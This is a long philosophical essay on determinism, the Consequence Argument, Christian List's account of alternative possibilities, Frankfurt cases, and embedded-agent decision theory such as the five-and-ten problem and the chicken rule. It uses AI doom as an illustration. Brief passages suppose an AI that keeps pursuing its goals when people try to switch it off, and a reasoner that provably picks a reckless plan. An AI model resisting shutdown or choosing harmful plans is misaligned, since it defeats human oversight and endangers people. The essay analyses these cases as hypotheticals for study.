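The best-known argument that determinism removes the power to do otherwise is the Consequence Argument, which Peter van Inwagen set out in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). It starts from the premise that if determinism is true, our actions are consequences of the laws of nature and of events before we were born. We have no say over either, so we seem to have no say over their consequences.

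One version uses an operator, N, for "no choice about". Np means that p is true and that nobody has ever had a choice about whether it is. □p means that p is logically necessary. The argument needs two rules:

- **Alpha:** from □p, infer Np.
- **Beta:** from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Under rule Alpha, nobody has a choice about logical truths. Under rule Beta, if nobody has a choice about one thing, or about whether a second is true if the first is, then nobody has a choice about the second. For example, if nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, or about whether life on earth ends if it does, then nobody has a choice about life on earth ending.

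Let H describe the whole state of the world at some time before people existed, let L be all the laws of nature, and let P be any truth, for example that a committee member kept her hand down during a vote.

| Line | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □((H and L) → P) | Determinism |
| 2 | □(H → (L → P)) | Line 1, by logic |
| 3 | N(H → (L → P)) | Line 2 and Alpha |
| 4 | NH | Premise: nobody has a choice about the distant past |
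| 5 | N(L → P) | Lines 3 and 4 and Beta |
| 6 | NL | Premise: nobody has a choice about the laws |
| 7 | NP | Lines 5 and 6 and Beta |

The committee member therefore had no choice about keeping her hand down. Since P could be any truth, nobody has ever had a choice about anything.

A similar but much worse argument infers □P from □((H and L) → P) and the truth of H and L. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) compares this to a fallacy about rain. Necessarily, if it is true that it will rain tomorrow, then it will rain tomorrow, but it doesn't follow that rain tomorrow is necessary. Likewise, a proof of doom from true premises would show that doom will happen, but not that it is necessary.

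Van Inwagen's conclusion is also weaker than fatalism. If line 7 holds for everything, the sick man had no choice about calling the doctor or about recovering, but it may still be true that he would have died without the call.

### A coin that nobody tosses

In 1996 the philosophers Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta is invalid. *How to Make Beta Better* (Hausmann, 2025) sets out their reasoning. Alpha and Beta together imply that if nobody has a choice about p, and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about "p and q". The derivation starts from p → (q → (p and q)), which is a logical truth, so by Alpha nobody has a choice about it. Since nobody has a choice about p, Beta implies that nobody has a choice about q → (p and q). Since nobody has a choice about q either, a second use of Beta implies that nobody has a choice about "p and q".

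Suppose that you could have tossed a coin but didn't. Let p be "the coin does not land heads" and q be "the coin does not land tails". Both are true. You had no choice about p, because you can't make a coin land heads, and no choice about q, because you can't make it land tails. But you did have a choice about "p and q", because tossing the coin would have made either p or q false. Alpha seems beyond doubt, so the mistake must be in Beta.

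Van Inwagen conceded the point and changed the operator. He now calls a truth "untouchable" if nobody has ever been able to do anything such that, if they had done it, the truth might have been false. If you had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads, so p is not untouchable and the counterexample fails. Hausmann argues that the Consequence Argument is valid with this operator, given standard principles for reasoning about counterfactuals, but leaves open whether its premises are true. Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield proposed another repair, which keeps the original operator and infers NP directly from N(H and L) and □((H and L) → P).

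The coin example exposes a faulty rule but does not refute the idea behind the argument. Philosophers still dispute whether the past and the laws limit what people can do in the way the premises require.

### Two ways of being able to break a law

The compatibilist philosopher David Lewis addressed this question in 1981. Suppose determinism is true and the committee member kept her hand down. If she had raised it, either the past or the laws of nature would have been different, since together they imply that she kept it down. It might seem to follow that if she was able to raise her hand, she was able to change the past or break a law of nature, which is absurd.

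Lewis answered by distinguishing two senses of being able to make a proposition false. In the weak sense, a person can do something such that, if she did it, the proposition would be false. In the strong sense, her act itself, or something it causes, would make the proposition false. Lewis held that the committee member could have made a law false in the weak sense but not in the strong one. Pruss (2010), in *Lewis on what we can do*, writes that Lewis denies that I can make B happen whenever I can do A and B would be the case if I did A.

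An everyday case shows why somemight deny this. A cautious sailor stays in port because of a bad forecast. He was able to sail, and if he had, the forecast would have been better, because he never sails on a bad one. But he can't improve a forecast by sailing.

Lewis thought that if the committee member had raised her hand, the past would have been the same until shortly before her decision, and the laws would have been very slightly different. Other philosophers prefer to keep the laws the same, in which case the past would have been at least slightly different all the way back to the Big Bang. On both views, raising her hand would not have caused the difference in the laws or the past.

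Compatibilists can use the distinction to challenge the Consequence Argument whichever sense of "able" it uses. If "no choice" means that nobody could falsify a truth in the strong sense, the premises about the past and the laws are true, but a compatibilist can deny that the conclusion follows. If it means that nobody could do so even in the weak sense, a compatibilist can deny one of the premises. Van Inwagen's "untouchable" is close to the weak sense, so Hausmann's defence of the argument's validity still leaves a compatibilist free to deny a premise.

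In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee defends Lewis against the charge that acting freely in a deterministic world would require the ability to perform miracles. But she thinks that, given his own view of laws, Lewis cannot rule out that people have this ability, and that his position needs a different account of abilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis defeats the attempt to reduce compatibilism to absurdity, but even the weak ability is hard to believe in. It is natural to think that we can do only what would require no difference in the past or the laws, and anyone who insists on this will conclude that people in a deterministic world can never do otherwise.

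Dennett replied with an analogy to a bad argument that there are no mammals. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, and there have been only finitely many mammals, so there can't have been any. In fact, mammals evolved gradually from animals that were not mammals. Dennett thought that choices that are up to me likewise came gradually from events that were not. Vallicella, in *Dennett on the Consequence Argument Against Compatibilism*, objects that the false premise about mammals is easy to spot, but Dennett never identifies a false premise in the argument about choice. The objection is fair, and Lewis's reply is stronger because Lewis says where the argument goes wrong.

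### One branch or many

The dispute matters for the trees of possible futures used in conditional proofs, because their branches can stand for two different things.

Suppose first that the paths in the tree stand for physically possible futures. If determinism is true, the present state and the laws of nature allow only one future, so the tree has a single path. "Doom comes on all paths" (AF doom) and "doom comes on some path" (EF doom) are then both true if that path leads to doom and both false if it doesn't.

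The same goes for any other event under determinism. If a bus is going to be four minutes late next Tuesday, its lateness was inevitable in this sense, which is Steward's narrow sense, before buses existed. Calling doom inevitable in this sense therefore adds nothing to saying that it will happen.

The branches can also stand for options. Suppose the earlier driver, who is travelling at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to stop, is looking at her phone 100 metres from the wall. Suppose too that the past and the laws settle that she will not look up in time. The crash is then inevitable on the tree of physical futures at 100 metres, just as it is at 30. On the tree of options, it is avoidable at 100 metres because she would stop in time if she braked, and it becomes inevitable only once she is less than 40 metres away. An investigator would need the tree of options to work out whether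 better brakes, or a phone that switched itself off, would have helped.

The small map of the future works in the same way. In the state Now, people can continue, slow or stop. If determinism is true, the past settles which of these they will do, but the map still shows where each action would lead. Built is a doomed state and Now is not, even if people are going to continue all the way to Doom. On the tree of physical futures, doom would then be inevitable from both states, and the difference between them would disappear.

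An incompatibilist may reply that the driver's braking was never a real alternative. That may be right, but it doesn't make the second tree wrong, because the tree shows what would happen if she braked, not whether physics leaves that possibility open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a popular argument that determinism turns life into a road without forks. It says that, without the metaphor, the argument's main premise is that we have a genuine choice only if acting otherwise is consistent with the actual past and laws, a premise that compatibilists deny.

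### Determinism and survival

Let D be the claim that doom will come at some time. If H is now a complete description of the present state of the world, determinism implies that one of these is true:

□((H and L) → D)

□((H and L) → not D)

If determinism is true, the present state of the world and the laws of nature fix whether humanity survives, but determinism alone does not imply which outcome they fix. The Consequence Argument applies to any truth P, so if it shows that nobody has a choice about a doom that is coming, it also shows that nobody has a choice about a survival that is coming. Anyone who argued from determinism alone that humanity is doomed could therefore use the same argument to conclude that humanity is safe.

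The Game of Life has the same symmetry. The row of three cells lasts forever. If one of the end cells is removed, each of the remaining two has only one neighbour on, so both go off and the grid stays empty. The same deterministic rule produces both outcomes, so proving that a pattern will survive or die out requires knowing which cells are on.

The sceptic asked whether a proof of doom would require a deterministic universe. Determinism would ensure that the truth about humanity's future follows from the present state and the laws, but nobody could tell from this what the truth was. A proof would also need facts about the present state, such as what AI systems can do and how the people who build them will behave. (Whether anyone living in the universe could gather enough of these facts and complete the calculation is a separate difficulty.)

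Even if doom could be completely derived from physics, people's decisions would still help bring it about. H includes the state of every human brain, so the derivation would include what people go on to think and decide. If it showed laboratories racing to build superintelligence and humanity dying as a result, the race and the doom would be co-fated, like the sick man's call to the doctor and his recovery. The derivation would establish that people will not stop, but a further argument about where their other options lead would be needed to show that stopping would not have saved them.

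## Does an agent need real alternatives?

A derivation of doom from physics would include people's future decisions. Some philosophers doubt that anyone really decides anything in a world where such a derivation is possible. If they are right, people in a deterministic universe can only watch events, as the sceptic supposed.

### Forks in the road

Christian List, the philosopher who told Scientific American that determinism is "level-specific", derives this worry from two propositions in *Agential possibilities* (2023):

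- An agent must sometimes face a choice between different courses of action, or "forks in the road".
- If the universe is deterministic, there are never any forks.

If agency requires real alternatives and determinism rules them out, a deterministic universe contains no agents. Helen Steward accepts both claims but still believes in agents, because she rejects determinism. The philosophers of neuroscience Patricia and Paul Churchland think that science has no place for the traditional idea of an agent with aims. Karin Boxer denies that agency requires real alternatives, and List denies that determinism rules them out.

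People who share Boxer's view can say that agency depends on whether a person intends or endorses what she does, even if she could not have done anything else. List thinks this account of agency is too weak. Other compatibilists keep the alternatives but read them conditionally, so that "she could have refused" means she would have refused if she had tried. List (2014), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, objects that a man may have an obsession so deep that he can never try. It may still be true that he would succeed if he tried, but we wouldn't normally call him able to do otherwise.

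On a related reading, "she could have" means she has a general disposition to succeed when she tries. List's counterexample is a pianist who usually plays a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. She has the disposition, yet she can do little at the audition to play better. List therefore wants to show that acting differently is possible outright, even if physics is deterministic.

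### How the agent's level can branch

Suppose the director of an AI laboratory must decide whether to start a dangerous training run. She wants the finished model and fears what it might do. Call this state of mind A. Her brain could be in either of two physical states, a₁ and a₂, which differ too little to affect what she wants or believes. The laws of physics turn a₁ into b₁, in which she starts the run, and a₂ into c₁, in which she cancels it.

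| | Physical level | Director's level |
|---|---|---|
| One possible history | a₁, then b₁ | A, then B (she starts the run) |
| Another possible history | a₂, then c₁ | A, then C (she cancels it) |

Each physical state has only one successor, but A can lead to B or to C.

The case relies on two relations between the levels. One is supervenience, which means the director's state of mind cannot differ unless her physical state does. The other is multiple realisability, which means more than one physical state can produce the same state of mind. Similarly, two flasks of gas can both be at 20 degrees although their molecules are moving differently.

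List's definition of determinism applies at either level. A history is a complete sequence of states, and a level is deterministic if any two possible histories that match up to some time also match afterwards. The two physical histories differ from the start, so they are consistent with determinism, but the director's two histories match at first and then diverge, so her level is not deterministic. List counts an action as possible for an agent if she performs it in some possible history that matches her actual one up to that time, as described at her level. By this definition, the director can start the run and can also cancel it.

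Multiple realisability does not guarantee a fork. If a₂ also led her to start the run, she would have no fork in A, however many physical states could realise it. Low-level chance doesn't guarantee one either. If a₁ and a₂ each led at random to b₁ or b₂, and she started the run in either case, the physical history would branch without her own history branching. List concludes in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* that lower-level indeterminism is neither necessary nor sufficient for higher-level indeterminism.

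This shows only that the levels can differ. To argue that people do have real alternatives, List turns to the sciences of human behaviour. Political scientists explain a vote by assuming that the voter could have chosen another party, and economists explain purchases in much the same way. List thinks we should provisionally believe in whatever our best theories of a subject require, provided that it is compatible with the rest of science. He points out that quantum mechanics does not mention unemployment, but it would be absurd to conclude that unemployment does not exist.

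List concedes that if our best theories of human behaviour turned out to be deterministic, they would refute free will as he understands it.

### Is the fork only ignorance?

An obvious objection is that the director is in fact in a₁ or in a₂, and that she seems to face a fork only because nobody knows which. Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, turns this objection into a small probability model. Applied to the director, his numbers give a₁ a probability of 0.3 and a₂ a probability of 0.5. The remaining 0.2 goes to a physical state in which she is not in A at all. Given only that she is in A, the probability that she will start the run is:

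0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375

The probability that she will cancel the run is 0.625, and the probability that she will start it is also above zero, so her history seems to branch. But in a deterministic world she is in one particular physical state. If that state is a₁, then a₁ has probability 1, and so does her starting the run. Gebharter concludes that the original probabilities describe what someone knows about her. They could explain why she feels free, but they do not give her a second possible action.

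List has a general reply to objections of this kind. He says that determinism at the agent's level is by definition about the agent's states, so pointing out that the microstate settles her action only repeats that physics is deterministic, which he had already granted. He also imagines a world with no lowest level, in which the even-numbered levels are deterministic and the odd-numbered ones are not. It would make no sense to ask whether that world was deterministic overall. This is a good reason not to treat determinism as a single yes-or-no question, but it doesn't help the director much, because her physical state settles what she does whether or not there is a deeper level.

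Another critic might say that the options in theories of choice are only the ones people imagine they have. List replies that decision theorists already distinguish the options a person has from the ones she considers. For example, a shopper who never looks at the bottom shelf still has the option of buying the cheaper brand there.

Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, objects that List's definition of what an agent can do presupposes compatibilism. Under the definition, only the past as described at the agent's level limits what she can do, whereas an incompatibilist thinks that the physical past limits her too. Birch connects the levels with the principle that an agent can do something only if it is also physically possible, given the past. On this principle, the director cannot cancel if she is in a₁. With this principle and the premise that nobody can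 change which states of mind the physical states produce, he rebuilds the Consequence Argument in List's framework.

List regards the Consequence Argument as a category mistake because it mixes talk of particles with talk of agents. Birch answers that List mixes them too when he says that states of mind supervene on physical states. Birch admits that a compatibilist can avoid this conclusion by rejecting his principle, but they would then have to say that people can do things that are physically impossible for them, which many compatibilists would rather not say.

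Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, illustrates that drawback with a deterministic machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom goes through, and a green light if it hits the surrounding surface. Someone who can see only the lights finds that either colour may follow a firing. On List's account, whenever the red light comes on, the green one could have come on instead. But suppose that a detector measures an atom's velocity after its release and shows that it will go through. Wright thinks it would then be very hard to maintain that the green light could come on this time. He thinks the same of a man who stays in London for the weekend and says that he could have gone to Manchester, because the man could not have gone without his atoms, and physics had already determined that they would be in London.

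List replies to this kind of example that "can" depends on context. He follows the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who holds that "can" always means "can, in view of" something. On his reading, a judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted differently means in view of the man's capacities as an agent, not in view of the whole history of his particles. Menges (2021), in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, doubts that everyday speech is so uniform. He imagines a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who once considered a career in law. Someone who asks whether she could have become a lawyer may want to know whether she had the talent, or whether it fitted her state of mind at the time. But they may also want to know whether any course of events open to her led to a legal career, and in a deterministic world none did.

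The critics are right about real alternatives. If the director is in a₁, cancelling was never compatible with the whole past and the laws, and describing her less precisely does not change this. List defends something closer to an option than a real alternative.

Even so, List's forks don't perfectly match a decision theorist's options. Suppose the director is so cautious that every physical state that realises her state of mind leads her to cancel. She then has no fork, by List's definition, but a decision theorist would still count starting the run among her options. List discusses the similar case of Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to renounce his criticism of the Church. List thinks Luther could have renounced it, but only by betraying his convictions. That may be true, but the history of Luther's decision doesn't show that his state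 of mind left both actions open in List's technical sense.

List also uses Luther to answer the worry that a fork would make choice a matter of luck. He says two actions may both be possible while the agent endorses only one and does it because she intends to. This answer fits Luther better than the director, who has the same wants and beliefs in a₁ and a₂. Whether she starts a dangerous training run therefore depends on a microscopic detail unrelated to her reasons.

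### Does acting require an open future?

In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Steward argued that determinism threatens action itself, whereas most philosophers who worry about determinism think it threatens free will. As List presents her argument, to act is to settle something that was not settled before. When List chose coffee over tea one morning, he settled that he would have coffee that day. In a deterministic universe, the past and the laws of nature would already have settled that, so he would have had nothing left to settle. Steward concludes that either the world is indeterministic or there are no agents, a view she calls agency incompatibilism.

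List agrees with her that acting means settling something, but he thinks the matter only needs to be open at the agent's level. Boxer replies that we can understand agency in a way that does not require anyone to close off previously open possibilities.

If we say that a football referee settled whether there was a penalty, we might mean that there was one only because he decided to award it. Determinism does not threaten this, since it can still be true that there would have been no penalty if he had decided differently. Or we might mean that nothing had fixed his decision until he made it, which determinism does rule out. Steward needs the second meaning. List reports that many people sense a conflict between determinism and real choice, though he adds that the evidence is not fully conclusive. This gives her view some support as an account of what people mean by choosing. But if she is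 right and the world is deterministic, referees still blow their whistles and players still stop, even if none of this counts as action.

### The man who could not have done otherwise

In 1969 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they were able to act differently. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not interfere unnecessarily. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, he will make Jones perform the action, perhaps by manipulating his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. It seems that Jones could not have done otherwise, but he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

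Critics such as David Widerker and Robert Kane asked how Black can know what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the example already assumes something like determinism, so an incompatibilist need not agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee it, Jones could still have decided differently.

Frankfurt's conclusion was about responsibility, and the case shows less about agency. Jones weighs his reasons and acts on them, which suggests that an agent need not be able to do otherwise every time he acts. But List's proposition requires only that an agent sometimes has alternatives, and Jones may have many on other days. The case does not refute Steward either. It may have been open until the last moment whether Jones would decide for himself or Black would have to step in, and Jones settled that. If we add that the past had fixed Jones's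 decision, Steward can deny that Jones acted at all.

Menges uses two cases to argue that blame doesn't require forks in List's sense. Charlie and Dadi are physicists who each murder a rival to stop her winning a Nobel Prize before they do. Their motives and reasoning are the same. The only difference is that more than one physical state could have realised Charlie's states of mind, while only one could have realised each of Dadi's. By List's definition, Charlie could have refrained and Dadi could not. Menges finds it implausible that this difference would make it fair to blame Charlie but not Dadi, and that judgement is hard to dispute.

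People could also be responsible for doom even if it was inevitable. Suppose a laboratory builds the system that destroys humanity, and a rival would have built the same system a month later if the laboratory had stopped. Unlike Black, the rival leaves the laboratory able to stop and guarantees only the outcome. But if the laboratory went ahead for its own reasons, such as profit, its directors could be to blame for a doom they could not have prevented. So we can't infer from their guilt that doom was avoidable, and a proof that it was unavoidable would not excuse them.

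### What this means for the original dispute

Steward's view is the strongest support for the sceptic. If a deterministic universe contains no agents, the people in it cannot change events in the sceptic's sense. But this wouldn't show that a proof of doom requires a deterministic universe. Steward's view also gives people who are confident that they act a reason to think that their universe isn't deterministic.

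The reader who proposed a conditional proof does not need to take a side, because "doom follows if nobody stops" can be true whether or not stopping is a real alternative.

Someone who adds that people could still prevent doom is making a further claim, which can mean two things that are easily confused. It may mean that stopping is an option and would work, and evidence about AI systems and institutions bears on that. Or it may mean that stopping is a real alternative, which depends on whether determinism is true. If determinism is true and people are not going to stop, the first claim can be true while the second is false.

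### Does a dangerous AI need real alternatives?

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, applies his account to machines. In his view, a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** it pursues goals on the basis of states that work like beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has more than one course of action to choose from.
- **Causal control:** those belief-like and desire-like states make the difference to what it does.

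Running a deterministic algorithm does not disqualify a system from having free will, for the same reason that deterministic physics does not disqualify a person. To decide whether a system meets the conditions, List asks whether we can explain its behaviour better by treating it as an agent that makes choices. A thermostat fails this test because a mechanical explanation is simpler. A chess computer also fails, since we can describe it as a rule that assigns one move to each position. A better candidate would be a military drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. List does not think that free will requires consciousness, or that free will is enough for moral responsibility.

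The chess computer is the most useful of these examples for thinking about doom. By List's test it has no free will, and if its program is deterministic, it has no real alternative to the move it makes. It can still beat nearly everyone who plays against it. It is a strong opponent because its moves depend on the position, so if you block one attack, it looks for another. A machine that was as good at finding ways to achieve its goals outside chess could be just as hard to stop. An argument for doom therefore needs a premise about what the AI would do in various circumstances, including when people try to switch it off, but it gains nothing from the premise that AI has free will or real alternatives.

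List's condition of causal control is relevant to that premise. He says that a state such as an intention makes the difference to an action if the action would not happen without the state and would happen with it in similar circumstances. For example, he would not raise his arm in a committee vote if he didn't intend to vote yes. If an AI's goal makes the difference to its behaviour in this sense, then people who know the goal can predict a lot about what the AI will do, and changing the goal would change what it does.

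Whether AI systems have such states is largely an empirical question. List cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode places and dates. This is evidence that the models represent the world, but it does not show that they have goals. List also considers an objection from the philosopher Sven Nyholm that many AI systems act only when prompted. He answers that their agency may be dormant between tasks, like that of a hibernating animal. Even a system that waits for instructions may choose a harmful way of carrying them out.

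If Steward is right that action requires an open future, an AI in a deterministic world cannot act and so is not an agent. But its outputs would still depend on its situation in the same way, and it would be no less dangerous to people who obstructed it.

### Does a warning have a point if nobody could have done otherwise?

People who want a proof of doom mostly want it as a warning. A warning has a point if it changes how people behave and the outcome is better as a result, and neither of these requires real alternatives. The objection that warnings are pointless in a deterministic world, because the past has already settled what people will do, is the Idle Argument applied to warnings instead of doctors. List notes that informing and motivating people usually influences them more effectively than trying to act on their brains directly.

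A better objection starts from Fischer's point that a benefit gives people a reason to act only if there is a path to it from where they are. If the director is in a₁ and physics is about to make her start the run, it may seem unfair, or even meaningless, to tell her she ought to cancel. But a warning is part of the path. If it persuades her, there was a path from where she was to cancelling. If it doesn't, an incompatibilist may say she never had a reason to cancel, though the person who warned her could not have known this and had good reason to try.

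Some warnings are pointless. A person with a compulsion may fully understand a warning and still be unable to act on it. And if humanity is already in a doomed state, a warning will not save it even if everyone obeys. Both warnings would still be pointless if the laws of physics involved chance.

Suppose, finally, that a colleague warns the director before she decides. Her state of mind is no longer A, because she believes that the run would kill everyone. Suppose also that every physical state realising this new state of mind leads her to cancel. If determinism is true and the past had settled that the colleague would speak, she had no real alternative to cancelling. By List's definition, she did not even face a fork. But if she would otherwise have been in a₁ and started the run, the warning prevented it. A fork after the warning would only have made the warning less reliable.

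## How a deterministic agent reasons about actions it will not take

The director who heeds her colleague's warning cancels the run because she believes starting it would kill everyone. In a deterministic world, her belief is about something that was never going to happen. We need to know what makes such a belief right or wrong, because a proof of doom that compares several policies also includes claims about actions that people will not take.

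### Options as entries in a search

Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*, a book about choice in a mechanical universe, describes a virtual world in the 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. A computer program specifies how this world starts and how to calculate everything that happens next. A creature in it stands between some fruit and a cliff. It works out where each move would lead and compares the results:

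| Option | Predicted result | Value to the creature |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | It eats the fruit | Good |
| Move left | It falls off the cliff | Bad |

The creature was always going to move right, but it does so because it compared the two entries. If the fruit had been on the left, the same procedure would have sent it left. Drescher thinks choosing is this kind of computation. Choosing really takes place even though its outcome was fixed in advance, just as adding up a list of numbers does. A creature that accepted the Idle Argument and skipped the comparison would get less fruit.

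On this account, an option is an action the agent considers in its search, along with the result it predicts. A route planner works in much the same way. It marks a station as reachable if a train runs there from a station it has already marked, without checking whether the laws of physics allow more than one journey. So "I could go to Leeds" can be true even if the laws of physics determine that the traveller will go to York.

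"Could" can also mean that something has some probability of happening. A householder who says the roof could leak tonight means that a leak is not too unlikely. If she says she could paint the kitchen tonight, she means that she would manage it if she chose to, even if there is no chance that she will. Evidence that governments are very unlikely to halt AI development is relevant to whether they could halt it in the probability sense, but not to whether they would manage it if they chose to.

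While a deterministic creature is still deciding whether to walk off a cliff, it doesn't know which way it will go, so neither move contradicts anything it knows. The same is true of most human decisions. Some people think this ignorance fully explains how the creature can reason about a move it won't make, but it doesn't explain what makes the predicted result of each move correct. If the creature had the two results the wrong way round, it would still be carrying out a search, and it would walk off the cliff. A creature that mistook a harmless slope for a cliff would avoid it and never discover the mistake. The explanation also doesn't cover an agent that can work out its own behaviour in advance, because that agent can know which move it will make.

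### When "if" is empty

In ordinary logic, "if A then B" is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. Logicians call this the material conditional.

| Do people stop? | Does doom come? | "If people stop, doom comes" | "If people stop, doom does not come" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | False |
| Yes | No | False | True |
| No | Yes | True | True |
| No | No | True | True |

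Anyone who proved that humanity will not stop building AI could then prove both that if humanity stops, doom follows, and that if humanity stops, it survives. Both conditionals are true if humanity doesn't stop, and they would contradict each other only if it did.

People don't reason like this in daily life. Suppose a shopkeeper promises a refund if your kettle breaks, and it never breaks. He has kept his promise, but you haven't learned whether he would have refunded you.

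Adding the laws of physics doesn't help. As before, let H be a complete description of the present, L the laws of nature and D the claim that doom will come, and let S be "people stop". If determinism is true and people are not going to stop, then H and L together rule out S. No possible world contains all three, so both of these are true:

□((H and L and S) → D)

□((H and L and S) → not D)

If a description of the world is complete enough to imply that people will not stop, we cannot learn what stopping would do by deducing consequences from it.

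The weakest of the four forms of conditional proof shows that doom follows from the present policy. Suppose somebody proves this and also proves that people will keep to that policy. If "doom follows under policy p" is only a material conditional, which is true whenever its "if" part is false, then doom also "follows" under every other policy, since people will adopt none of them. This turns the weakest claim into the every-policy claim without any new facts about AI. The small map of the future avoids this problem because its table gives a next state for every action, including those that nobody takes.

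Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain why agents in the real world have no table that gives an outcome for each action. A video game player is outside the game, so they can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. An agent inside the world it is trying to influence has only that world, and its own action is a fact about that world. Conditional probability doesn't remove the difficulty. The probability of doom given that people stop is the probability of both together, divided by the probability that they stop. If they certainly won't stop, both probabilities are zero and the result is undefined.

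### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that cares only about money and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It reasons without error and takes the five.

The agent, A, and its universe, U, are both short computer programs, and each can refer to the other's code.

- A spends a long but limited time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A takes 5, U pays x, and if A takes 10, U pays y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10.
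- U pays whatever A takes.

You would expect A to find no proof that favours the five, and so to take the ten by default. But consider this sentence, P:

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)

Let T be the system of axioms in which A looks for proofs, and let Prov(P) mean that T proves P. Löb's theorem, which applies to any such system that is strong enough to do arithmetic, says:

If T proves "Prov(P) → P", then T proves P.

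An article in Inference explains why Löb's theorem is surprising. If the axioms of a theory T are sound, whatever T proves is true, so "Prov(P) → P" is true for every sentence P. Yet by the theorem, T can prove "Prov(P) → P" only if it can prove P.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. A finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, A takes 5.
3. U pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
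4. A does not take 10, so the second half of P is true because its condition is false.
5. So P is true. Steps 1 to 4 used only logic and the code of the two programs, so T can carry them out, and it proves "Prov(P) → P".
6. By Löb's theorem, T proves P.
7. A finds this proof and takes 5.

A takes the five because it has proved that taking the ten would pay nothing, and that statement is true only because A takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although every step is valid and P is true. Thinking for longer would not help A, because finding the spurious proof itself takes time. Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

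*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to step 2 on the grounds that A might first find a proof that the ten pays more, and stop looking. To rule this out, A would have to prove that its own axioms are consistent, which it cannot do. This is a good objection to an agent that acts on the first proof it finds, but the agent described above takes the ten only if its whole search finds no proof in favour of the five. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by treating the two bills differently. If the agent acts on a proof in favour of either bill, its choice depends on the order in which it searches.

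People are unlikely to make this mistake. In a comment on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), Demski imagines somebody who knows that she will take the ten and tries to picture herself taking the five. She may decide that she would only take the five if she were blind. This absurd belief is harmless because she takes the ten anyway. An agent gets into trouble when it has equally absurd beliefs about the better option. Suppose a laboratory let a program like A choose between a cautious plan that works well and a reckless one that works badly. The program could choose the reckless plan and have a valid proof that the cautious one leads to doom.

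An outside analyst can make a similar mistake. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a procedure for finding the best action that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and recommends the first action that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. They apply it to a program that always outputs Low, in a world where High is worth 3, Med is worth 2 and Low is worth 1. If the procedure examines Med before High, it recommends Med, because the program provably never outputs Med, which makes "if it outputs Med, the outcome is 3" provable. Someone who had proved that humanity will never stop would have the same problem if she used this procedure to find out what humanity should have done.

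### Doing what you have proved you will not do

One repair is to have the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. Researchers call this the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". As long as its axioms are sound, the agent never finds such a proof, because it would then take the action and make the conclusion false. It therefore can't dismiss an option by first proving that it won't take it. In the comments on *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant says that given enough time, this agent will prove that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10.

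If the axioms are faulty, the rule can force a harmful action. A self-driving car that had "proved" it would never steer off a bridge would have to steer off it. Garrabrant also points out that the rule only works reliably if the agent's prover draws every consequence of what it has proved. A less systematic prover might fail to prove "I take 5" but prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2". This would not trigger the rule, and the loop could start again.

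Another repair leaves the agent's code out of the axioms it reasons with, so the agent can no longer prove step 2 of the argument. A comment on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* points out that this restores the barrier between the agent and the rest of the world. That may be acceptable for a program choosing between banknotes, but it doesn't help an agent whose rivals have read its code.

### Trying things at random

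An agent could also take a random action now and then. If it takes the ten-dollar bill 1 percent of the time, that action no longer has probability zero, and the agent can learn that it pays 10. The agent has to act at random, because being uncertain about its action is not enough. When a reader suggested adding a little uncertainty, Garrabrant replied that an agent that never took the other action would have no justification for being uncertain.

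Such experiments are dangerous when mistakes are permanent. Garrabrant's example is an agent that shuts itself off. An agent with a 1 percent chance of taking a fatal option at each decision has a 63 percent chance of taking one within a hundred decisions.

Random trials can also be misleading. Suppose you and an opponent each choose heads or tails, and you win if the choices match. Your opponent can't foresee your choice, but she knows how likely you are to choose heads. She chooses heads if that probability is below one half and tails otherwise. If you choose heads 1 percent of the time, she always chooses heads, so you win whenever you choose heads. You conclude that heads is the winning choice and start choosing it 99 percent of the time. She switches to tails, and you lose nearly every round.

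### Setting the action by hand

The standard method in statistics and economics is an intervention on a causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl made precise. The model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. To find out what would happen if an agent took the ten, you cut the arrows leading into its action, set the action to "takes 10", and follow the arrows leading out to find that U pays 10. This works even if the agent was never going to take the ten, because the method doesn't use the causes of its action.

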